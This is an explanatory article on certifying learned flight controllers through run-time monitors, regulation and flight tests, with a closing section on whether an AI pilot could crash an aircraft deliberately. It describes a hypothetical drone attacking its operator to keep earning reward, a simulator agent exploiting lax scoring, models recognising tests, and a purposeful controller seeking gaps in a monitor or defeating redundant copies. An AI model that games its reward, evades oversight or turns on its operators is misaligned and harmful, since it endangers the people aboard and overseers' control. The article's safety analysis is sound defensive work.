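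The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls the links between requirements and software "broken" when training replaces design. The FAA also expects failure modes and effects analysis to be difficult, because engineers may be unable to identify how a network could misbehave.

Tests that run every line of code are also much less informative for a neural network. The network runs the same few lines of multiplication and addition whatever its inputs, so a single test can run them all. That test reveals almost nothing about how it would respond to other inputs, because the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

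Testing every input is impossible. A controller with ten inputs, each rounded to 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations. At a million tests per second, testing them all would take about 3 million years. Ordinary software can have just as many inputs, but an engineer can read a rule and see that it treats every height between 100 and 500 feet alike, so one test can replace thousands.

Computer scientists can prove some properties of small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks designed to advise drones on avoiding other aircraft. Each had only five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. The team proved most of the properties it checked and found an input that made one network violate another. Networks that interpret camera images are far larger, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification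 of realistic systems as still out of reach.

### How the monitor decides

Run-time assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was first meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems were running. In a 2001 article, Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea, because its sophisticated control laws were backed up by ones based on those of the older 747. *GURU* (2026) describes how the method later spread to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. The standards body ASTM International published a run-time assurance standard for drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in a 2021 revision.

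The system repeats the same steps many times during a flight:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict where that command would take it by the next check.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the control surfaces. If not, the monitor discards the command and the backup flies the aircraft.

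In the third step, "safe" means within the safe set, which contains only the states (combinations of height, speed, attitude and so on) from which the backup can keep the aircraft out of danger indefinitely. An aircraft 100 metres up in a steep dive may be outside this set, because it may already be too late for any controller to save it.

In symbols close to those of *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), *x* is the current state, C_p(*x*) is the command from the learned controller and C_a(*x*) is the command from the backup. S is the safe set, and F(*x*, *u*) contains every state the aircraft might reach by the next check under command *u*, allowing for gusts and errors. The command that reaches the control surfaces is:

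C_p(*x*) if F(*x*, C_p(*x*)) ⊆ S; otherwise C_a(*x*)

An aircraft that starts inside S stays there, because at each check either the monitor confirms that the learned controller's command leads to another state in S, or the backup takes over from a state where it can keep the aircraft safe. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it holds even if the training went badly. Run-time assurance limits what the controller can do without making it more reliable.

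Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft is flying at 100 metres per second over flat ground and must stay at least 150 metres above it. The aircraft is descending at 10 degrees, or about 17 metres per second. The backup needs one second to take effect and then pulls up at 1.5 g. The formula used earlier for terrain warnings gives the height lost in the pull-up:

100² × 0.0152 / (9.81 × 0.5) ≈ 31 metres

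With another 20 metres to allow for errors in the sensors and the model, the lowest safe height in this descent is:

150 + 20 + 17 + 31 = 218 metres

The monitor checks once a second, and the learned controller keeps proposing the same descent.

| Height now | Predicted height one second later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 258 m | 240 m | Command passes |
| 240 m | 223 m | Command passes |
| 223 m | 206 m | Backup takes over |

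The backup stops the descent at about 175 metres. If the monitor had waited until the aircraft reached the 150-metre limit, the aircraft would have sunk to about 102 metres. The lowest safe height also depends on the descent angle, and at 20 degrees it would be about 327 metres.

### What the guarantee depends on

The safe set has to be correct, and it is hard to calculate for a real aircraft. A grid with 100 values for each of three variables has a million points, but with ten variables it has 10²⁰, the same number that made exhaustive testing impossible. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) discusses this rapid growth in the number of states, which engineers can avoid by using barriers. A barrier is a formula whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so engineers need to prove only that the backup never lets the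 value fall below zero. In the example, the barrier is the aircraft's height minus the lowest safe height for its descent angle. A cautious formula makes the safe set smaller than it could be, so the monitor steps in earlier than necessary.

The definition of a safe set can also overlook a danger. A safe set defined only by height above terrain would have included every moment of the Helios flight until the fuel ran out.

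The monitor depends on accurate sensors. If the height reading in the example were 200 metres too high, the monitor would start the recovery when the aircraft was at 23 metres, and the aircraft would hit the ground. Several independent sensors reduce this risk, but a camera is harder to check, because the only software that can interpret its images may be another neural network. A second copy of that network gives little protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components often share the same faults, and proposes that the learned and safety parts of the system work together more closely to interpret sensor data.

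Such cooperation must not let the learned controller influence the monitor's decision in ways the monitor's designers did not intend. The controller must not be able to alter the monitor's program, memory or terrain map, or to bypass the monitor and move the control surfaces directly. Engineers can run the monitor on a separate processor and connect the actuators only through its switch. An earlier design called Neural Simplex sends limited information from the safe controller to the complex one, which reduces unnecessary takeovers. Sending information the other way is more dangerous, because if the monitor relied on the learned controller's estimate of position, one error could affect both.

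There must also be enough time to recover, which makes landing the hardest part of a flight to monitor. An aircraft about to touch down cannot always climb away from a problem. The monitor needs a different safe set for this phase, based on factors such as the aircraft's speed and position over the runway, and it must choose between landing and going around while both are still possible.

The backup must perform as the monitor's designers assumed. If the aircraft were overloaded and could manage only 1.2 g, it would lose 77 metres of height in the pull-up instead of 31, and would sink to about 128 metres, below its limit.

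The safety case therefore depends mostly on the monitor and backup. Suppose the learned controller outputs a fatal command once in 1,000 flight hours. To meet the certification limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor and backup together could fail in at most one in a million of those cases. This is realistic only if both are simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The switching rule must also suit the particular aircraft and task, so approval for one design does not carry over to another.

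The FAA's roadmap raises the questions of how anyone would know that the monitor's model is correct, how confident an approver should be in the backup, and why a system that can guarantee safety should be only a backup. The last is the easiest to answer. In the example, the backup can keep the aircraft away from the ground but cannot deliver the cargo. The other two have no general answer yet.

### Flight tests of learned controllers

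The best-known tests used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force adapted to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, learned software flew it for more than 17 hours at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, counted 21 test flights by September 2023, during which developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In some of these flights, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

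The safety pilots on board could switch off the learned software but, according to DARPA, never needed to during the dogfights. The X-62A also had a form of run-time protection, because its control system can return the aircraft to the standard F-16 flight controls if the software under test exceeds preset limits.

A simulator contest in August 2020 had shown why such limits matter. A learned program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, partly by making head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The program had learned to win under the simulator's scoring, which did not enforce those rules.

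The X-62A flights are good evidence that learned software can control a fighter in demanding manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Twenty-one flights without a crash rule out only a crash rate above about 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence, and pilots were ready to take over throughout.

There is much less published flight-test evidence for combining a neural network with run-time assurance than for Auto GCAS, an early example of the same pattern. Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, reported one such test in 2022, with a network designed for collision avoidance. Auto GCAS monitors human pilots, who normally stay well clear of the limit, while a learned controller may fly close to it if its training rewarded doing so. The controller's monitor and backup could then have to intervene much more often.

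### What regulators allow

By December 2026, the FAA and EASA had published plans, guidance and draft rules for machine learning, but neither had a general route for approving a learned controller with full authority over an airliner. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned AI", which developers freeze before it enters service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. EASA's 2024 concept paper sorts systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems can act while a person supervises and can override them. At Level 3, a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

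In November 2025, EASA also proposed formal rules, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324.

| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Plan published in 2024 | Frozen software, starting with low-risk uses | Learning in flight, which it leaves to research |
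| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | Reinforcement learning, Level 3 and the most critical functions |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 | Binding requirements |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2, trained with or without labelled examples | Reinforcement learning and generative AI |
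| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Development of systems that developers train before installation | Learning in flight |

The FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for frozen software, because those rules require a safe result and do not prescribe how to write programs. There is not yet an accepted method for showing that the software complies, so for now the agency agrees on the evidence with the manufacturer on each project. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ended in 2024, assessed run-time assurance and still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

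The FAA's incremental approach makes small drones a likely starting point. Software that could make an airliner lose control might need level A, but the FAA says level D may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft.

EASA set more explicit limits in its 2024 concept paper. It will initially accept software trained on labelled examples only if no item in the machine-learning part needs level A or B. For software trained without labels, it will accept only level D items. A learned controller with full authority over an airliner's elevator would need level A, so it falls outside these limits. EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of any item in the machine-learning part, so a level A monitor could not justify developing the learned controller to a lower level. This appears to remove one of the main benefits a manufacturer might seek from run-time assurance.

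That position is cautious but reasonable while there is so little flight data. It could become too strict if engineers can show that a monitor is independent.

EASA (2026) took comments on Issue 03 until 12 August. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second rule proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA intends to extend the framework to reinforcement learning and generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for defining the conditions in which a learned system may operate, but no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting those objectives.

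The industry standard should fill some of this gap, but it is late. When EUROCAE circulated a draft for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

The clearest exclusion is software that keeps learning in flight. Inspectors can test a frozen program and know that the same program will fly, but a program that keeps learning may be different by the next flight. In principle, run-time assurance would still keep such an aircraft inside its safe set, because the safety argument does not depend on the controller. It would not ensure that the aircraft kept doing its job well, since a controller that learned to fly badly could trigger the backup repeatedly.

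### Merlin and other cargo aircraft

The American company Merlin is seeking approval for a system that would fly a small aircraft from take-off to touchdown. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, reports that New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority completed its third software review of two of the system's components in August. This review checks that developers have tested the software against its requirements. The FAA is taking part so that it can consider approving the system in the United States. Final certification is still to come.

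One component is the computer that directs the aircraft's flight path. The other is a communication system that uses machine learning to process air traffic controllers' speech, replies by radio and turns spoken headings, altitudes and speeds into commands. Merlin and the New Zealand authority have agreed on what evidence the communication system will need, but this does not mean the authority has accepted the evidence.

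An error in speech recognition would have the same effect as a pilot setting the wrong altitude. If a controller cleared the aircraft to 14,000 feet and the software recorded 4,000, the flight control computer could fly accurately to the wrong altitude. A simple monitor could reject 4,000 feet by comparing it with the minimum safe altitude for the area, without processing any speech. This check could not catch a wrong altitude that was clear of terrain but occupied by another aircraft.

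For now, a person can make that check. Muntean's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a demonstration for CNN in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for cargo. The system handled the radio calls and landed the aircraft, but a test pilot sat at the controls and said "Authorize" before it turned to a new course. Merlin, the company developing the system, has made hundreds of test flights and has a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring it to C-130 cargo aircraft. Its chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that the company was not "flipping a switch to uncrewed airplanes".

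Reliable Robotics, another American company, flew a Caravan with nobody on board in November 2023. Its certification plan, which the FAA accepted that year, relies on existing rules without special conditions or exemptions. An autonomous aircraft does not necessarily need a learned controller, and certification under existing rules is easier if the software that flies the aircraft follows written requirements.

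### The YFQ-42A crash

The US Air Force is testing the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 6 April 2026, one crashed after taking off from an airport in the California desert, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics, which builds the YFQ-42A and owns the airport, changed the software and resumed flights six weeks later.

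A joint review with the Air Force traced the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Weight determines how much lift an aircraft needs to climb, and the centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls. An autopilot with the wrong figures can command too much movement or too little. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) describes the autopilot as newly designed and high-performance.

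The April crash was a case of faulty computation, like Qantas 72 but without a crew who could take over. The fault was in the layer below the aircraft's "AI pilot", so the crash does not count against that software. The AI pilot is separate mission software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, which chooses manoeuvres and passes them to the autopilot. *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) records that the YFQ-42A flew its first mission with the Collins software in February.

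The fault would also have defeated a monitor that checked only the mission software. Even if the monitor had rejected every dangerous manoeuvre, the recovery would have gone through the same faulty autopilot. If the monitor had used the autopilot's weight calculation, it might also have predicted a recovery that the aircraft could not fly. To survive, the aircraft would have needed a separate backup that could cope with a wrong weight, and enough height for the backup to work, but an aircraft that has just taken off has very little height to spare.

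Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, defended the approach as "failing forward", and the Air Force says it prefers to accept risk in testing rather than in operations. That risk is easier to justify when testing an uncrewed aircraft over a desert than a cargo aircraft over a town.

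## Whether an AI pilot could crash an aircraft on purpose

A run-time monitor rejects dangerous commands whatever their cause. Engineers usually design it to guard against bad training or software faults, but in principle it would also stop a controller that tried to crash the aircraft deliberately. Such a controller would need a model of the world good enough to predict the crash, a goal the crash would serve, and enough authority over the controls to cause it.

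Certified autopilots can move the controls but do not predict collisions, so an airliner's autopilot follows its target in the same way whether the path ahead is clear or ends at a mountain. A terrain warning system can predict a collision but cannot move the controls. Auto GCAS on the F-16 can do both, but its engineers gave it only one objective, to avoid the ground.

Large language models come closer to having the other two. They can explain why descending below a ridge in cloud is dangerous, and training can give them tendencies that work like goals, including some their developers did not intend. But no airliner in service gives such a model authority over its flight controls.

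A controller might predict a crash and carry on, even if crashing was not its goal, because its training gave it no reason to avoid one. In the 2020 simulator contest, the program that beat an F-16 pilot risked collisions because the scoring did not penalise that risk. The safeguards would receive the same commands whether or not the crash was the goal, so it makes sense to treat the two cases together. A controller that obeys a malicious person is a different problem, because the goal is the person's and the remedies are those for a wrong instruction or tampering.

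### The 2023 drone story

The best-known account of an AI attacking its own operator came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in 2023. Willison (2023) quotes the society's report, which described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. According to the report, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

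The story spread quickly, but the society corrected its report on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton admitted misspeaking and said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test* carries the same correction above its original account. Hamilton did not withdraw the warning, however, and Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the colonel as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

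The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. It does illustrate a real kind of design error, in which training rewards a result even when a person has decided to forgo it. The imagined drone also had a badly placed safeguard. It needed the operator's approval to attack a missile site but could apparently fire at other targets without it. A separate lock on every weapon release would have protected the operator whatever the drone had learned, and such a lock is easier to check than the effects of training.

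### What language models can do in a cockpit

Researchers have begun to test general AI models on tasks close to flying. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting a failed engine and dealing with an electrical fire, on two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a twin-engined Piper. The models read simulated instruments and set switches, while an imaginary human pilot controlled the flight path. A run counted as a success only if the model met every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule.

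The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its runs, and the weakest in 12.3 per cent. Each model tried every task three times, and even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times on only 53.4 per cent of the tasks. The models had no checklist, which made the test harder than the same emergency would be for a real crew.

In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restoring engine power, but left something else undone. The models broke a safety rule in 296 of the failed runs, and in all but 20 of those they also left the task incomplete. They broke a safety rule in about 11 per cent of all runs, although GPT-5.6 Sol did so in under 3 per cent.

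Yuan and colleagues also read the records of 557 failed runs by four models. The most common problem was inconsistency, usually a model skipping a step it had carried out in another run. In other cases a model gave a reason that sounded sensible but contradicted the handbook. One model treated an active electrical fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out, and carried on. These look like the errors of an unreliable assistant, but the study did not measure motive. If a model had deliberately skipped a step without explanation, the record would look the same.

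Predicting where an aircraft will go next is a more basic skill. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 41 models could predict an aircraft's next position and attitude, using data from real light-aircraft flights. In a closer comparison, language models had average errors of roughly 11 to 14 on the study's scale, compared with 7 for a specialised forecasting program. Their errors were largest in the climb and on the approach to land, when the aircraft is near the ground and its speed, height and configuration are changing together. Most of these models were already old when the study appeared, and none of them flew a real or simulated aircraft.

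Other models have flown real drones. The AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs developed Drone-Bench, which tests whether a model can write the software for a drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and compared 15 models with baseline software that its staff had built using coding agents. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the baseline on four parts in its best runs and on three on average. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline did. But its map of the office was poor, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

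That crash shows why purpose cannot be inferred from the outcome alone. The model was steering towards an opening shown on its map, but the map was wrong. An investigator with only the flight path would see a drone flying steadily into a wall, and a deliberate crash might look the same.

In Drone-Bench, the models wrote code for the drone to run instead of steering it themselves. Andon Labs explains in a discussion titled *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* that models were very bad at choosing each movement in turn, and that doing so made the drone too slow to follow anyone. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of direct control with newer models in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*. In simulation, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached its target and correctly reported its arrival in 64.4 per cent of runs,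 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 46.2 per cent. Gemini typically took 3.5 seconds to choose each action, and Claude took 2.9 seconds. Both often lost moving targets.

An airliner on final approach at 140 knots covers about 250 metres and sinks 43 feet in 3.5 seconds, and an autopilot corrects the elevator many times in that period. A language model in an airliner would therefore be more likely to choose altitudes and routes for an autopilot than to move the control surfaces itself. Leading companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

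Low scores also don't rule out deliberate harm, because crashing an aircraft takes less skill than landing it safely. The Germanwings co-pilot began the fatal descent by changing one number on the selector panel. A model with the authority to set that number could cause a crash long before it was good enough to replace a pilot. Passengers are protected today because language models lack this authority, but airlines and manufacturers could become more willing to grant it as the models get better at flying.

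### What each safeguard assumes

Aviation's existing safeguards were designed for broken parts, wrong data and mistaken crews. Each rests on assumptions that a purposeful controller might not satisfy.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | Whether it holds against a controller acting on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant computers | Most channels will not be wrong in the same way at once | Not if the channels are copies of that controller; possibly if the others are built differently |
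| Run-time monitor | The safe set, sensors and backup are sound, and the controller cannot alter them | Yes, for the dangers that the safe set covers |
| Terrain warning | The position data are correct, and whoever hears the alarm wants to avoid the ground | Yes with an alert crew; a warning alone does nothing on an uncrewed aircraft |
| Pilot disconnection | A pilot notices in time, and the controller cannot block the switch | Yes, if both assumptions are true |
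| Testing before service | The controller behaves in service as it did in the tests | Not reliably |

Of aviation's safeguards, redundancy would lose the most effectiveness against an AI pilot that meant to crash the aircraft. Copies of a learned controller share its goal as well as its weights, so three copies would issue the same harmful command and outvote any computer that issued a different one. A flight computer with different software and a simpler task, like the A320's secondary computers, would be more useful if it could overrule the learned controller.

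The monitor holds up better, because its safety argument covers every command the controller could send. The failure rates that engineers calculate for it do not carry over so easily. The earlier example allowed the monitor and backup one failure per million fatal commands, because those commands came only once in 1,000 flight hours. Suppose instead that the controller produces a fatal command on every two-hour flight, and that the monitor then shuts it out until landing. The rate becomes:

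10⁻⁶ per flight ÷ 2 hours = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This is 500 times the certification limit, and it would be higher if the monitor handed control back after each rejection. In practice, an airline should ground the fleet after the first few rejections, so the monitor also needs to report every one. But even the figure of one in a million assumes that the controller hits the monitor's weak spots only by chance. A controller acting on purpose, like an outside attacker, might hit them more often.

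Whether pilots can disconnect learned software depends on which system it replaces. If it replaced the autopilot, the pilots could press the disconnect button and fly the aircraft themselves, as they do now. If it replaced the flight control computers of a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilots' own stick commands would pass through it even with the autopilot disconnected. They would need something like the Boeing 777's direct mode, which bypasses those computers. The simplest precaution is to use learned software only where the pilots can disconnect it.

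The pilots also have to be awake. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8 per cent of 7,200 pilots had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The survey was published by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions and campaigns on fatigue, and it covered the busy summer season, so it probably overstates the year-round problem. A microsleep lasts only seconds, and the other pilot is usually awake, but the result makes it hard to rely on one pilot's constant attention.

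Testing an AI pilot before it enters service provides weaker evidence than usual because some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Testers can at least avoid relying on a model's own account of what it did. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes trials of language models commanding simulated drones. The researchers judged each flight from separate telemetry and logs, checking the altitudes and positions the drone reached. This catches a false report, but it cannot show how the model would behave on a different flight.

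### Two pilots, one pilot or none

On a two-pilot airliner, either pilot can disconnect the automation if it gives a harmful command. Manufacturers have proposed smaller crews for other reasons, which would reduce that protection. Under extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review whether single-pilot commercial flights were feasible, and Airbus later worked with Cathay Pacific on long-haul flights with reduced crews.

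Supporters of smaller crews argue that little happens in cruise, that automation has already replaced the navigator, radio operator and flight engineer, and that using fewer pilots would save money and ease pilot shortages. However, in a study commissioned by EASA, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found that having one pilot fly alone in cruise would leave most of an airline's costs unchanged unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. They did not expect regulators to do so.

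The study could not show equal safety, partly because the researchers found no technology that could replace cross-checking between pilots for every task and decision. In one simulator exercise, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and no one noticed the mistake until the other pilot returned. In an earlier simulator study by other researchers, pilots took an average of a minute and a half to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, a performance that existing sensors cannot match.

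The resting pilot would be only a partial backup. The study considered rest periods of up to two and a half hours. Previous research suggests that grogginess can last 35 minutes after waking, and the Germanwings descent took only ten. If the automation had commanded a similar descent and the pilot on duty had been asleep or missed it, the resting pilot would have had to wake up, understand what was wrong and act while still groggy.

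A single-pilot airliner would have to rely on its automation even more. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) concludes that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself, because it might need to abort a take-off, choose an airport and land after the pilot collapsed. To show the danger of having no backup, it cites American accident data from the 1980s, when scheduled airlines had 51 cases of an incapacitated pilot and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot.

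Automation that takes over from a collapsed pilot needs nearly full authority, and it has to stop a confused or slumped pilot from interfering with the controls. But if it can shut the pilot out, the pilot is no longer a dependable safeguard against it. Malicious pilots raise the same dilemma over authority, but it is harder here because the software would have to judge whether the only person able to overrule it was fit to do so. A fixed rule could let any deliberate response from the pilot restore manual control, but a hostile pilot could use it too, as with Garmin's Autoland.

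Of the three arrangements, single-pilot flying may therefore carry the highest risk of a deliberate crash. It leaves a malicious pilot alone in the cockpit and gives the automation wide authority with only one person to check it. An uncrewed aircraft removes the risk from a pilot on board. Pilots have deliberately crashed airliners, and there is no recorded case of automation doing so. But no automation with a goal of its own has been in a position to crash one, so this record is weak evidence about which would be safer in future.

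An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to hear a warning or press a disconnect button, so it depends on the monitor, an automatic recovery system and perhaps a pilot on the ground. The German pilots' union Vereinigung Cockpit argues in *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab* that data links for a ground pilot are not secure or fast enough for airliners. If the aircraft carries only cargo and flies over empty land, a crash may kill no one, so regulators can reasonably accept weaker evidence than for an airliner. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is already preparing for such flights by including Level 3 systems in its latest concept paper on AI.

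EASA has paused its work on single-pilot airliners. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, it will reconsider letting one pilot fly alone in cruise once manufacturers have built and tested "smart cockpit" systems. These systems would have to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide an autonomous backup.

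The international pilots' federation IFALPA sees the study as proof that its concerns were justified but expects the debate to continue, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reports that Airbus is likely to continue its research. In fairness to the manufacturers, the study found equal safety unproven but did not find the idea unworkable. However, they had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers could not count those systems towards safety.

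In September 2026, the FAA also ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain small Cessna Citation jets, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) gives the reasons as fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. Those breaches were human failings unrelated to AI, but they show that an arrangement that is safe on paper can depend on conditions people do not follow.

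Similar pressure could weaken human supervision of AI. Anthropic expects that once models reliably pass thresholds like the Drone-Bench baseline, people will be tempted to treat human oversight as a cost. Pressure to reduce airline crews began well before language models, and a capable AI pilot would make smaller crews more attractive.

### Whether the motive matters

Some engineers would say that an AI pilot's motives don't matter if an independent system enforces its limits. An aircraft can fly into the ground only if something moves its control surfaces or fails to move them in time. If a separate, verified computer decides which commands reach those surfaces, and can recover the aircraft by itself, a malicious command is no more dangerous than a mistaken one. This protection doesn't depend on knowing the AI's intentions, which no test can reliably determine.

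The opposing view is that engineers designed aviation's safety methods for random faults and honest mistakes. Engineers choose which dangers a monitor covers. A random fault is unlikely to fall into a gap in their list, but a controller with a model of the world and a harmful goal could recognise one. On this view, an AI pilot should count as a possible insider threat, and both security and safety engineers should assess it.

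Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. Independent limits are most convincing against a specific danger such as terrain, where engineers can define the safe condition precisely and check it with a map and a few sensors. They are less convincing as a defence of the whole flight, because nobody can list every way an aircraft might be harmed. They also have to stay independent through years of software updates and cost-cutting, and the 737 MAX showed how a function can expand beyond what its original safety assessment covered.

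One practical way to combine the two views is to give the learned controller no credit for safety. Engineers would assume that it sends the worst possible command at the worst possible moment on every flight, then check whether the rest of the aircraft could survive. The monitor and backup would have to meet the one-in-a-billion limit by themselves, and the controller could have only as much authority as they could contain.
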